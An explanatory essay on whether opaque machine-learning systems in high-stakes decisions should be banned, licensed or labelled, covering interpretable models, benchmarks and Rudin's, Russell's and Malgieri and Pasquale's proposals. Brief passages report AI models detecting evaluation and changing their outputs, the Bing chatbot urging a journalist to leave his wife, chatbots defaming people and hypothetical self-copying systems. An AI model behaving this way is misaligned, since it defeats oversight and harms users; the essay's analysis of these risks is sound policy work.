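# Should opaque machine-learning systems be banned or labelled unsafe, and are warnings enough?

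## What makes a system opaque, and what can be done about it

Machine learning is a way of making computer programs without writing out their rules. Programmers choose a general form and a training procedure, and the procedure fits the program to examples, such as old loans and whether the borrowers repaid them, scans with and without tumours, or large amounts of text. Many of the resulting programs are opaque systems, or black boxes. People cannot follow how they turn inputs into outputs, either because someone keeps the process secret or because it is too complex. Companies and public bodies use such systems in high-stakes decisions, which deeply affect someone's life, such as those about bail, loans or medical treatment. Proposals for dealing with opaque systems range from a ban to a brief disclaimer.

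A phone operator in Austria refused a woman a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit-rating firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy. Yet the information she received, including her score, showed that her credit standing was very good. She went to the data protection authority, which ordered the firm to tell her how the assessment worked. The firm had said only that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her equal weight, and it challenged the order in court, claiming that its method was a trade secret. It lost in October 2019 but still told her nothing more. The dispute eventually led to the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), which sets out these facts.

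A court in Vienna appointed an expert to work out what the woman would need to understand the refusal. The expert asked for her data, the formula, the value the formula gave to each fact about her, and the bands within which different facts earn the same value. That sounds a lot like a points table. If so, the system was probably fairly simple, and nobody could explain it to her because the firm had not disclosed how it worked.

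### Three sources of opacity

In a 2016 article, "How the Machine 'Thinks'", the researcher Jenna Burrell distinguished three problems that people had been calling "opacity": deliberate secrecy, a lack of technical knowledge, and complexity that even experts can't understand. The legal philosopher John Danaher, who summarised the article in *What's happening inside the black box?* (2016), calls them intentional, illiterate and intrinsic opacity. The distinction matters here because solving one of these problems doesn't help with the others.

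Secrecy is the easiest cause of opacity to remove, at least on paper, because people created it and can end it. Owners usually defend it by saying that the method is valuable and that people who knew it would game it. Danaher suggests changing the secrecy laws or, where full publication would do damage, appointing auditors to inspect the system on the public's behalf, much as regulators inspect medicines. Ignacio Cofone, a law professor at Oxford, doubts the worry about gaming. He argues in *The Black Box is Usually a Choice* (2026) that it holds only if people can easily change what the system measures without really improving. Someone who raises their credit score by paying every bill on time for years, for example, has become a better borrower.

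Some opacity comes from a lack of technical knowledge, and publishing everything about a system would not remove it. Most people could do nothing with the source code of a credit model, and neither could most of their lawyers. The remedies are teaching, specialist journalists and, in a dispute, expert witnesses. Courts have long used experts for engineering and medicine, so dealing with this kind of opacity requires little that is new.

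Opacity caused by complexity is the hardest kind to address, because even experts cannot explain the system's decisions. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman, whose categories differ slightly from Burrell's, describes three responses in *Through a Glass, Darkly* (2020): find new forms of explanation, accept that some machine decisions have none, or keep machines out of some decisions. Danaher thinks the only real solution is to redesign the system so that it does not depend on a mechanism this complex. Cofone is less pessimistic, noting that engineers who cannot say why a particular input produced a particular output can still say what data went in, how they tested the system and how often it errs. That information is useful, but it would not have told the woman in Austria why she was refused.

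Burrell's list may also need additions. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, points to AI models that detect when they are being evaluated, with nearly 80 per cent accuracy, and adjust their outputs in response. An inspector with complete access to such a model may still be unable to predict what it will do in ordinary use, so disclosure helps much less here than it does when the problem is secrecy.

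### Why a points table is easy to follow and a network is not

A hypothetical lender gives applicants 30 points for two years without a missed payment and 15 for three years at the same address, subtracts 25 for an unpaid court debt, and lends to anyone with 40 or more. An applicant who meets all three conditions gets 30 + 15 − 25 = 20 and is refused. She can see that the court debt led to the refusal, since she would have had 45 points without it. She can check whether the debt is really hers, and she can object that moving house is weak evidence of whether people repay. This scoring system is an interpretable model, a model simple or structured enough that a person can follow how it reaches each output. It also makes the refusal contestable as *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (Leonelli, 2026) defines the word, meaning that the person affected can examine the reasoning, find the point she disputes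 and challenge the decision there.

A neural network, the kind of program behind most current AI, also multiplies and adds. Its basic unit, the artificial neuron, takes some numbers x₁ to xₙ, multiplies each by a learned number called a weight, adds the results and, in a common design, replaces any negative total with zero:

output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the w's are the weights and b is one more learned number. The neurons are arranged in layers. According to *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, each neuron in an ordinary network sends its output to every neuron in the next layer, so there are a million weights between two neighbouring layers of 1,000 neurons each. Every step is school arithmetic, and anyone who has the weights can repeat the whole calculation.

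Nobody can follow how a large machine-learning model computes its output, partly because the model contains so many weights, the numbers it learns in training. According to *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026), the largest models have hundreds of billions or trillions of them. A person who read one weight per second, day and night, would need almost 32 years to read a billion. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin notes in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that people can handle about seven items at once, give or take two.

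Patience would not be enough either, because a weight deep inside a network usually has no meaning as clear as "unpaid court debt", which is what −25 means in the points table. The weight multiplies the output of a neuron that has already mixed together everything before it. Whether a neuron outputs zero also depends on the rest of the input, so the same court debt could lower one applicant's score and raise another's, and there is no single line for anyone to dispute. Bathaee (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, describes the decision as spread across thousands of neurons. He adds that some older methods with no deep network are just as opaque, because they sort cases by geometric patterns in spaces with too many dimensions to picture.

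Even the people who build neural networks can't easily understand them. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) explains that engineers design the rules of training but not the behaviour that results, and that the trained network is a web of connections no human can easily decipher. The training process is also hard to understand. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes the opacity of a network's predictions from the opacity of how it learned to make them. It attributes the second partly to sensitive dependence on starting conditions, which is also found in complex natural systems.

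Opacity is a matter of degree. Most readers couldn't follow a points table with 500 lines, and the Austrian case suggests that even a short one helps nobody while it remains unpublished. A simple model also can't always replace a network. A lender can swap a network for a points table and measure the effect on its losses, but, as Leonelli remarks, nobody can replace a language model, a network that produces text, with a decision tree.

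### Opaque, inaccurate and unsafe

A system can be opaque, inaccurate or unsafe without having either of the other two faults, though people often speak as if opacity alone made a system bad. Opacity depends on how well people can follow the system, accuracy on how often its outputs are wrong, and safety on how much harm it does in use.

AlphaGo, Google's program for the board game Go, was opaque, but it played superbly and harmed nobody. It beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, partly through a move that Lee said no human would have played. Chesterman recounts that its programmers could not explain how it arrived at its strategies. The invented lender's table could easily be clear but wrong about who repays. An insurer could do harm even with a model that is both transparent and accurate, if it used a short, legible formula to forecast which patients would cost it the most and then dropped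 them.

Regulators have long approved drugs whose mechanisms nobody fully understands if clinical trials show that they do more good than harm.

Still, the three properties are connected in practice, because opacity can hide the other two. *Brokerage in the Black Box* mentions image classifiers that labelled huskies as wolves when there was snow in the background. Such a classifier can do well in tests if the wolves in the test photographs stand in snow and the dogs do not. Someone who could see that it was using the snow would catch the mistake, and so would someone who thought to test it on a husky in snow. Much of the dispute over black boxes is about how far anyone can count on testers to think of such cases.

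Another objection to opacity does not depend on error rates. Chesterman lists three dangers of opaque decisions: they may be worse decisions, they may rest on forbidden grounds such as race, and they may lack legitimacy where the reasons are part of what makes a decision acceptable. His main example is the sentencing of Eric Loomis in Wisconsin. The judge cited a high-risk score from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates whether a defendant will offend again, and imposed six years in prison. Neither Loomis nor his lawyer could see how the program had reached the score, so Loomis could not have answered it even if COMPAS had been perfectly accurate. It was not very accurate; Rost cites a study that found it only marginally better than untrained volunteers.

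### Responses, from strictest to mildest

An outright ban forbids opaque systems in some area of life, however well they perform. A conditional ban forbids them unless a stated condition holds; in Rudin's version, the condition is that no interpretable model does the job equally well. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives individuals the right not to be subject to significant decisions made entirely by machine, with exceptions for contracts, legal authorisation and explicit consent. This rule restricts automation, whether the system is a clear points table or a neural network, though people sometimes mistake it for a ban on black boxes.

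Under prior approval, a developer must show a regulator that a system is safe or justified before putting it to use. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices this way. By early 2025, according to Rost, it had authorised more than 1,250 devices that use AI or machine learning, about three-quarters of them in radiology.

A duty to give reasons leaves the system in use but requires whoever uses it to explain individual decisions. The woman in Austria won such a right when the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the GDPR entitles people to an explanation of the procedure and principles that a firm actually applied to their data, and that handing over a complex formula does not count as one. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), suggests telling people how far different data would have changed the result. Regulators have begun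 to enforce the duty. In September 2025, Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 for failing to explain automated refusals of credit cards, according to datenschutz-notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*.

When the system is too complex to follow, such reasons can come from an after-the-fact explanation, in which a second method approximates the black box and accounts for its output. They can also come from the written reasoning (chain of thought) that a language model produces before its answer, though this may not reflect what produced the answer. If neither is good enough for the law, the duty becomes stricter. Bathaee warns that a transparency rule can in effect ban every type of system that cannot comply, so the order from strict to mild is only approximate.

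A still milder measure is a duty to publish facts about how a system performs overall. Cofone's example is nH Predict, a program that a UnitedHealth subsidiary used to forecast how long elderly American patients would need care after leaving hospital. Denials of such care more than doubled after the program went live. According to a lawsuit, patients who appealed won about nine times in ten, but fewer than one in 500 appealed. People with strong cases are presumably more likely to appeal, so the nine in ten cannot be taken as the error rate for all denials. But it would have given a regulator ample reason to ask questions, and the company could have published it without revealing any code.

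The mildest response is a notice to the user. An identity notice tells people they are dealing with an AI. A general warning tells them the system can be wrong, without saying when or how. A specific warning names a particular way the system fails, or something its operator has told it to do. In the Loomis case, Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges keep consulting COMPAS, provided that the scores came with written warnings about their limits and did not determine the sentence.

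A warning doesn't change the system, so it can only help by changing what its readers do. Researchers distinguish trust, which people report, from reliance, which means letting the output affect one's decision. A doctor can say that she distrusts a diagnostic program and still change her diagnosis to match it. Over-reliance means accepting an output that is wrong. Most warnings are requests for verification, which means checking an output against another source before acting on it.

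### Four positions

One camp would keep opaque systems out of high-stakes decisions, either entirely or wherever an interpretable model would work. Another would ban opaque systems until their developers have proved them safe. A third would judge every system by its test results and not object to opacity in itself. A fourth would leave opaque systems in use and rely on labels, notices and disclosure requirements.

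Supporters of a ban and supporters of testing disagree about how much a ban would reduce accuracy and whether tests find the faults that matter. People who want systems proven safe before use disagree with nearly everyone else about who should bear the risk while the evidence is missing. Requiring reasons for a black box's decisions raises the question of whether after-the-fact explanations can be trusted. The case for notices depends heavily on whether people act differently after reading a warning. Legislators have tried some version of most of these ideas, so the camps also disagree about what the resulting laws have achieved.

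## The case for banning black boxes in high-stakes decisions

In 2017 the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, recommended that public agencies in fields such as criminal justice, health care, welfare and education stop using black-box systems. A House of Lords committee took a similar position in its 2018 report *AI in the UK*, but did not limit it to public bodies. The committee thought it unacceptable to deploy an AI system that could substantially affect someone's life unless the system can fully and satisfactorily explain its decisions. It accepted that this might delay some uses of deep neural networks.

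Neither recommendation made an exception for a black box that is better than the alternatives. A public hospital that followed AI Now's advice would have to give up an opaque system even if it caught a disease earlier than anything else available. Rudin proposes a ban with such an exception and argues that hardly anyone would need it.

### What Rudin would forbid

In *Transparency, Explainability, Intellectual Property, & Copyright*, a written statement for the US Senate, Rudin proposes that regulators ban black boxes from high-stakes decisions "unless no equally accurate interpretable model can be constructed for this task". The rule is for tabular data, the kind that fits in a spreadsheet, and for outcomes nobody can know in advance, such as whether a borrower will repay. At a minimum, she wants it to cover bail and parole, home loans and many decisions in health care.

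She allows exceptions for a black box that is 100 per cent accurate and for one whose results people can easily check. A program that searches a hospital's accounts for double payments could stay in use because a clerk can look up the two entries. But her definition of a black box includes any formula its owner keeps secret, so the ban would also cover a simple points table that a credit agency refuses to publish.

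Rudin's earlier paper proposed a slightly different ban, which would forbid a black box when an interpretable model with the same performance exists. A seller could argue under that wording that its black box is legal until somebody produces such a model, whereas the Senate wording makes the ban the default.

The paper also proposes a weaker alternative that would require organisations introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are. They could keep the black box, but they would have to try interpretable methods too, and everyone could see how much accuracy the black box added.

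### Why she wants a ban

According to *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which Rudin co-wrote, machine learning developed around low-stakes tasks such as reading handwriting and choosing online advertisements. An advertiser who guesses wrong loses very little, but even one mistake in a bail or parole decision can be too many.

Mistakes are also harder to catch when nobody can follow the calculation. Rudin gives the example of Glenn Rodriguez, who lost his chance of parole because of a miscalculated score from COMPAS, the program in the Loomis case. COMPAS needs more than 130 facts about a person. If clerks got 1 per cent of entries wrong, a rate Rudin uses for illustration, about 73 per cent of forms with 130 entries would contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰), compared with about 3 per cent of forms with three entries. This is partly an argument against long forms, since the same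 typing errors would occur with an interpretable model that had 130 inputs, but the person affected would have a better chance of finding them.

Rudin also worries that judges may misread the scores. COMPAS doesn't take the seriousness of the current crime into account, and she suspects that many judges don't know they are supposed to add it themselves. A judge who wrongly assumes that the score includes the crime will give the crime too little weight. Publishing a list of the inputs would solve this particular problem without a ban.

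Secrecy can hide much worse faults. A federal judge ordered New York City's Office of the Chief Medical Examiner to disclose the source code of software it used to analyse mixtures of DNA from several people. Rudin reports that doubts about the software's accuracy then emerged and that it eventually went out of use. The judge later noted estimates that the chance of a wrong conclusion was above 50 per cent for mixtures from four or more people. Disclosure was enough in that case because outsiders could understand the code.

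Rudin doesn't think companies can fix these problems by attaching an explanation to each output. She argues that an after-the-fact explanation must sometimes be wrong, because if it always matched the black box, nobody would need the black box.

She also doesn't expect the market to solve the problem, because a company that sells a secret model collects its fees even if the model's errors keep people in prison longer. Her example of a cheaper alternative is a list of three rules that a program called CORELS learned from records in Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. The list would probably be hard to sell, even though its error rates on the Florida data are similar to those of COMPAS.

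The three rules are good evidence that courts are paying for secrecy they don't need, but matching COMPAS is poor evidence that a simple model can match the best complex one. COMPAS isn't a product of machine learning, and Rudin herself says that it would count as interpretable if its owner published it. If simple models can't match the best complex ones, the conditional ban would do little.

### Models that fit on an index card

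A points table from Rudin's paper gives an idea of what she would put in place of a black box. It estimates the risk that someone will be arrested within three years of release. The person gets one point for having at least two prior arrests, another if the number passes a higher threshold, one for any arrest under a local ordinance and one for being 18 to 24 at release. Being 40 or older takes a point away. The total gives the risk:

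| Score | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of arrest | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

Someone aged 22 with two prior arrests, neither under a local ordinance, scores 1 + 1 = 2 and has an estimated risk of 73.1 per cent. Someone aged 45 with the same record scores 1 − 1 = 0, for a risk of 26.9 per cent. The whole difference comes from age. The percentages follow the formula

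risk = 1 / (1 + e^(1 − score))

so each extra point multiplies the odds of arrest by e, about 2.7.

The table looks like something an experienced parole officer might have jotted down, but an algorithm chose the items and the points. Such algorithms look for the model with the lowest value of

error on the training data + λ × size of the model

where λ (lambda) is the price of complexity. For a rule list, error means the share of cases the list gets wrong. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce that share by at least one percentage point to earn its place. Points tables use a smoother measure of error and count the items that carry points.

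Finding the best model is hard because there are many candidates. If each of 20 possible items can have any whole number of points from −10 to 10, there are 21²⁰ possible tables, or about 3 × 10²⁶. Rudin's group developed methods that rule out huge numbers of candidates at once and often finish within minutes, whereas one of the group's medical collaborators had spent months trying to build a table by hand.

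Rudin's main medical example is 2HELPS2B, which her laboratory developed with neurologists to estimate a critically ill patient's risk of a seizure. A neurologist examines a recording of the patient's brain activity, adds up points for certain features and reads the risk from a table. The name is a reminder of the items, with the final "2B" standing for brief rhythmic discharges, which count for two points. Rudin says that it is the only AI model in use in critical-care brain monitoring and that it is as accurate as any black box anyone could build from the same data.

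The words "the same data" matter because the neurologist does the hard work of recognising patterns in the recording, and the model only has to combine a few findings. A neural network given the raw recording would perform a different task, and it might detect things the neurologist doesn't write down.

### Are interpretable models as accurate?

Rudin's claim of equal accuracy is mainly about tabular data, where a column usually means something by itself, such as a person's age or number of missed payments. The outcome is often uncertain too. Two people with identical records may behave differently after leaving prison, so every model makes many mistakes, and a complex one may have little room to improve on a simple one. With raw data such as images and sound, the situation is different. A single pixel gives almost no information about whether a photograph shows a chair, but the right answer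 is usually clear, and a complex network can get it right more than 99 per cent of the time.

Rudin also has a more technical reason to expect good interpretable models. She calls the set of models whose error is close to the lowest achievable the Rashomon set. A model f belongs to it if

error(f) ≤ error(best model) + ε

for some small tolerance ε (epsilon). With limited data, many different models can meet this condition. Suppose a model is right 70 per cent of the time and a lender tests it on 1,000 people. The measured accuracy will typically be off by about 1.4 percentage points through chance alone, so a one-point lead over another model may be luck. If the set is large and varied, Rudin argues, it probably contains a simple model. That is a reason to look for one, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists, and she presents the idea as a theory that still needs testing.

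A 2018 contest gave the theory some support. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, released data on borrowers and asked entrants to predict who would default. The organisers told them to build a black box and then explain it, apparently assuming that an interpretable model would not be accurate enough. Rudin and her colleagues instead submitted an interpretable model, which won the FICO Recognition Prize. She reports that interpretable models and black boxes performed equally well on these data. According to her Senate statement, newer algorithms have since produced models for the same data that are as accurate as deep learning and small enough to fit on an index card.

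Rudin is hardly a neutral judge of her own contest entry, so it helps that others have tested the same data. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, compared 16 kinds of model on 51 tabular data sets, including FICO's. One of the 16 was the explainable boosting machine, an interpretable model developed at Microsoft Research. Liyanage and Thayasivam (2025), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability*, describe how it works. The model learns a separate curve for each input and adds up the results:

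score = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here β₀ is a starting value and each f is a curve that anyone can plot, such as one showing how the risk of default changes with income. The model can also include terms for pairs of inputs. A points table is a simple additive model whose curves are flat except for a few steps.

The table below compares the additive model with the best other individual model on eight of the data sets, using each model's best version. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case, such as a defaulter, above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For the other two measures, lower is better.

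| Data set | Measure | Additive model | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FICO home-equity loans | AUC | 0.799 | 0.801 |
| Give Me Some Credit | AUC | 0.865 | 0.867 |
| Credit-card default | AUC | 0.784 | 0.788 |
| Diabetes | AUC | 0.840 | 0.844 |
| Diabetes in US hospitals | AUC | 0.665 | 0.672 |
| Bankruptcy of Polish companies | AUC | 0.964 | 0.981 |
| Maternal health risk | log loss | 0.557 | 0.405 |
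| Noise from aircraft wing sections | typical error | 1.935 | 1.074 |

Rudin was right about FICO's data, where the gap of 0.002 is smaller than the variation between test splits. The gaps are also small on the other consumer credit data and the two diabetes datasets, and on the "Is this a good customer?" dataset, the additive model scored highest.

But she goes too far in her Senate statement when she says that tabular problems do not benefit from complex models. On the Polish bankruptcy data, the additive model ranks 3.6 per cent of pairs wrongly, nearly double the 1.9 per cent for the best other model. The gap is also large on maternal health risk, the sort of subject she wants the ban to cover.

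Over all 51 data sets, the additive model did clearly worse than the leaders. Erickson and colleagues rate models with the Elo system from chess, in which a lead of 400 points means ten expected wins for every loss. The best network scored 1569 and the additive model 1292, so the network should win about five times in six. But Elo ratings depend only on which model wins, so a lead in the third decimal place counts as much as a large one.

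Rudin could fairly object that benchmarks like this leave out the main advantage of an interpretable model. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed data set. Her team gained much more by looking at what the models were doing, finding faults in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from, and starting again. Erickson and colleagues test models on data as they stand, and acknowledge that reworking the inputs could change the ranking. But a team that knows its data well can also rework the inputs of a black box, so the grid project doesn't show that an interpretable model would always catch up.

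Black boxes have also improved since Rudin wrote her paper. The strongest models for tables are now tabular foundation models, large networks trained in advance that can make predictions for a new table without further training. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) presents a family of these models built around a network with 220 million learned numbers. The strongest version ranks first of 89 methods on the TabArena benchmark and beats the best method of any other type on 96 per cent of the test splits. Other neural networks, which are also black boxes, still do better after careful tuning on very large tables and on some tables where the test cases come from a new group or a later period.

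Progress of this kind weakens a conditional ban without any change in the law, because the ban stops applying to a task once a new black box outperforms the interpretable models on it. The ban is likely to last longest for predictions such as loan defaults, which depend so much on chance that even very different models perform about equally well. In 2025 an earlier version of TabPFN scored 0.801 on FICO's data, 0.002 more than the additive model.

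For images, Rudin makes a more cautious claim. Her group's network for identifying birds compares parts of a new photograph with parts of typical examples. It might match a bird's throat and feathers to those of a clay-colored sparrow, score each similarity and add up the scores. Rudin reports that such networks are about as accurate as the black boxes they are based on, though harder to train. A viewer can see which parts matched and how much each match counted, but a deep network still computes the similarities, so the process remains partly opaque. Her proposed ban doesn't cover raw data such as images.

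### When the black box is better

*Stop comparing spells*, a defence of interpretable methods in medicine, considers a difficult hypothetical choice between two models that predict cardiac arrests in intensive care. One uses five measurements that doctors understand and detects 75 per cent of imminent arrests. The other combines hundreds of measurements in ways nobody can fully follow and detects 85 per cent, or 100 more in every 1,000. The article argues that such gaps often arise because developers have put too little effort into the interpretable model.

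That may often be true, but it doesn't help the patients in the meantime. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* cites the opposing view that doctors must use whatever technology gives the best health outcomes on average, even if it is opaque. It adds that interpretable models can't adequately handle many real problems. If this is right, it is a strong objection to AI Now's recommendation but hardly one to Rudin's, since her rule would let the hospital use the better model.

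Opponents of black boxes usually cite a case from the 1990s, when researchers tried to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could treat the low-risk ones at home. A neural network made the most accurate predictions, but another program had learned from the same records the rule that asthma lowers a patient's risk of death. The pattern was real because hospitals treated pneumonia patients with asthma so urgently, often in intensive care, that they died less often than other patients. Sending them home would have deprived them of that care. The researchers decided against using the network, which had probably learned the same pattern and perhaps others that nobody had spotted.

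In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Rich Caruana, who had trained the network, and his colleagues fitted an additive model to pneumonia records. This model also learned that asthma lowered risk, but the effect was visible as a separate term, which doctors could correct or remove.

The pneumonia case is a problem for Rudin's exception as well as for her opponents. Asthma patients in the records did die less often, so a model that used this pattern would score better on other records from the same hospitals. Under a rule that compares accuracy on past cases, a black box could earn its exemption partly by learning a pattern that would kill people if doctors acted on it. A regulator who took the case seriously might sometimes have to prefer a less accurate interpretable model, which Rudin's wording doesn't require.

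The story doesn't prove that only interpretable models are safe, either. Somebody still had to look at the asthma term and realise what was wrong with it. A doctor who suspected a problem could have tested the neural network by entering the same patient with and without asthma. Rudin describes an X-ray network that relied on the word "portable", which appeared on images from a certain type of machine. She says this would not have gone unnoticed with an interpretable model, but the researchers who studied the network did notice it. The advantage of the additive model is that it shows all its terms, including those nobody thought to check.

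### Who would have to prove it

To enforce Rudin's ban, a regulator would first need to decide what counts as interpretable. She says no single definition can work for every field, and that models range from fully transparent to only lightly restricted. An additive model with 200 curves, for example, is easier to inspect than a neural network but still too large to take in at once.

*No silver bullet* argues that even when a model is very short, people can't be relied on to explain it correctly and without irrelevant detail. For example, a reader applying the three Florida rules to a 30-year-old man with five prior offences will note that he isn't 18 to 20, isn't 21 to 23 and has more than three priors, so the list predicts an arrest. But his age is irrelevant, because the list predicts an arrest for everyone with more than three priors. This is a fairly mild objection to the ban, since *No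 silver bullet* also says that a computer can work out the exact explanation very efficiently for rule lists and decision trees.

The law would also have to define "equally accurate". The tiny gap on FICO's data is a tie by any sensible standard. But a lender with millions of records could reliably measure a gap that small, and could keep its black box if the law demanded exact equality. The regulator would therefore have to say how much accuracy people should give up for a model they can follow. Rudin would like to avoid that question by showing that the trade-off rarely exists.

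She would place the burden of proof on the organisations that make and sell black boxes, and she suggests that selling one when an equally accurate interpretable model exists could count as false advertising. But nobody can prove in general that no such model can be constructed, and a company that fails to find one may not have looked very hard. Proof is possible only within a narrow class of models. CORELS, for example, can certify that no other rule list built from the same conditions strikes a better balance between errors and length on the training data. That would not rule out a better points table or additive model, or a better rule list built from conditions that an experienced loan officer might suggest.

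A company that wants to keep its black box also has little reason to search hard for an interpretable model. Rudin complains that researchers already tune rival methods badly to make their own look better, and a seller has more money at stake than they do. A company could comply with her weaker proposal by briefly trying a decision-tree method from 1984 and reporting the poor result. She expects the risk of criticism to discourage this, but critics can check the comparison only if they can repeat it.

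They need data to do that. Researchers could build a rival to COMPAS because the Florida records were public, and entrants could challenge FICO's assumptions because FICO had given them its data. Hospitals and banks usually can't publish their records, but a regulator could hold them and test models that others submit. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology already does this for face recognition, and Rudin wants it to test other kinds of algorithms too.

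A public contest would be a reasonable way to apply Rudin's condition. The regulator could release anonymised data, keep some cases back for the final test and offer a prize for an interpretable model that comes within a set margin of the black box. Rudin has suggested paying developers a lump sum for such models and then releasing them to the public. If several skilled teams tried and failed, that would be much better evidence than the seller's word that the task is impossible, though it wouldn't be proof. The regulator could then allow the black box for a few years and run the contest again.

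Contests cost money, and so do interpretable models, which take more computing and expert time to build. Rudin thinks the expense is worthwhile when the stakes are high, though she admits that many organisations have nobody trained to build such models. She also concedes that too broad a ban could drive companies away from areas where machine learning might help. A small hospital could end up with no model, so the case for a ban there depends on how well its doctors do without one.

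## The case for forbidding opaque systems until they are proved safe

Rudin's ban would not cover chatbots, because no interpretable model can perform as well. Critics worried about large language models prefer to require prior approval. Under that rule, a developer would have to wait if nobody understood a system well enough to show that it was safe.

### The comparison with aviation

The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell put this view to a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023. In his testimony, *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023), he says that for most of AI's history researchers built systems from parts they understood, much as aeronautical engineers do, and could usually predict how a system would behave. Deep learning replaced much of the design work with training, and the resulting systems often perform well.

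Good performance can mislead, though. Russell's group studied Go programs rated more than 1,000 Elo points above the best human player, a lead that means over 300 expected wins for every loss. Yet an average human player could beat them with an unusual but legal style of play that a human opponent would easily counter.

Russell also argues that language models may have acquired goals that nobody can identify. They learn by imitating human writing, and people write to persuade, to sell things or to win somebody's love. A model that imitates them well may pick up the same aims. His example is "Sydney", the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine, which produced page after page urging the New York Times journalist Kevin Roose to leave his wife. One strange conversation is weak evidence of a goal, since the chatbot may only have been imitating love stories. But Microsoft responded by limiting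 conversations to five prompts, which suggests it couldn't find the cause.

Russell wants to apply a rule from older industries to AI. Makers of aircraft, nuclear plants, medicines and even sandwiches have to show that their products meet set safety criteria before they sell them. He says of AI providers who can't do this, "If that's not possible, so be it." The *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), which he gave to a Senate forum that December, concentrates on this one principle.

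Aviation suits his argument better than medicine does. An engineer can calculate the load at which a wing should break and then bend a real wing to check. Because she knows which conditions matter, a limited number of tests can cover them. Nobody has a comparable theory of language models. Drug regulators rely on trials, so the comparison with medicine supports requiring evidence but not understanding.

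Russell can accept this, because his rule doesn't forbid opacity as such. It would allow an opaque system if its developer could show that it was safe, and would forbid even a fully transparent system that copied itself onto other people's computers. Opacity matters to him because it removes the most convincing way to show that a system is safe.

Russell admits that nobody can yet write a criterion that would forbid only the systems that threaten humanity. Nobody has a template for a safe design either, of the kind that exists for nuclear power. The December statement therefore proposes starting with proof that a system will not do certain plainly unacceptable things, such as copy itself, break into other computers, reveal classified information or defame real people. A system that did any of these would have to leave the market. Meeting these requirements wouldn't show that a system was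 harmless, but Russell expects such rules to push developers to research how to make their systems predictable.

### A licence for high-risk systems

The legal scholars Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale (2023), in *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence*, apply the same burden of proof to more ordinary harms. Under their proposal, a high-risk system is unlawful until its provider has shown that it is secure, non-discriminatory, accurate, appropriate and correctable. They use the definition of "high-risk" from the draft of the EU's AI Act, which covers AI in products such as cars and medical devices and in areas such as education, employment and policing.

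The provider must give the regulator a justification, which differs from an explanation. An explanation would give the reasons for the low credit score of the woman in Austria, while a justification would show that scoring her that way was right and lawful. A justification therefore needs a norm and proof that the decision meets it. Malgieri and Pasquale take their norms mainly from the GDPR's data protection principles. For instance, an employer who says that a program picks the worthiest candidate would have to show that the program doesn't use facts irrelevant to that purpose, such as religion or the chance that someone will take maternity leave.

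The licence would depend on the use as well as the program. Researchers examined how people who had searched Bing for information about Parkinson's disease had moved the mouse six months earlier. Machine learning picked out tremors too slight for a person to notice. A ban on black boxes would prevent the use of this program for early diagnosis. Under licensing, a health care provider could get a licence for that use, but a company that wanted to turn such people away could not.

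One practical reason to act before release, according to Malgieri and Pasquale, is that blocking a system later can hurt people who already depend on it. In early 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked the companion chatbot Replika and then ChatGPT, which distressed many users who had come to depend on them. Malgieri and Pasquale think the authority was right to act, but by then it had to either distress these users or let the systems' harms continue. A check before release would have avoided that choice.

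Proponents of licensing would begin with the largest companies, perhaps those whose systems affect more than a million people, and fund the regulator partly from licence fees. Small firms would face lighter duties but no exemption, since a start-up that grades students can do a lot of harm. Proponents also suggest audits and licence renewals, because a company might lower its standards after it gets a licence.

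The proposal is less clear about which systems it covers. In some places Malgieri and Pasquale presume only high-risk systems unlawful, and in others they extend the duty to justify to every AI system, which would presumably include spam filters. Much would also depend on the officials who grant the licences, because "fair" has no settled meaning and the GDPR doesn't define it. Malgieri and Pasquale concede that the standards bodies likely to do part of this work in the EU would need investment before they could handle civil rights questions.

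In the United States, companies might also object that requiring a licence to process information restricts free speech. Malgieri and Pasquale compare the licence to a parade permit, which protects public safety and doesn't depend on the marchers' message.

Opacity would count against an applicant for a licence, because providers would have to give people meaningful information about how a system reaches its decisions. But Malgieri and Pasquale accept that explaining one decision by a deep network may be nearly impossible, and in such cases they want other safeguards. A regulator could therefore license an opaque system and refuse a transparent one, such as a lender's points table.

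### Would such a rule forbid every language model?

Russell's list includes defamation, and he mentioned in his July testimony that ChatGPT had falsely accused an American law professor of sexual harassment and an Australian mayor of bribery. Developers had trained their models to avoid harmful answers, which made such answers rarer but did not eliminate them. If developers had to prove that a model would never defame anyone, no language model from 2023 could have been sold, and probably none of today's could be either.

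Russell would not see this as a refutation. He found no obvious way to fix the problems that come from imitating humans without giving up on language models in their present form as a route to general-purpose AI. He also thought companies were unlikely to do this when billions of dollars were going into the work each month.

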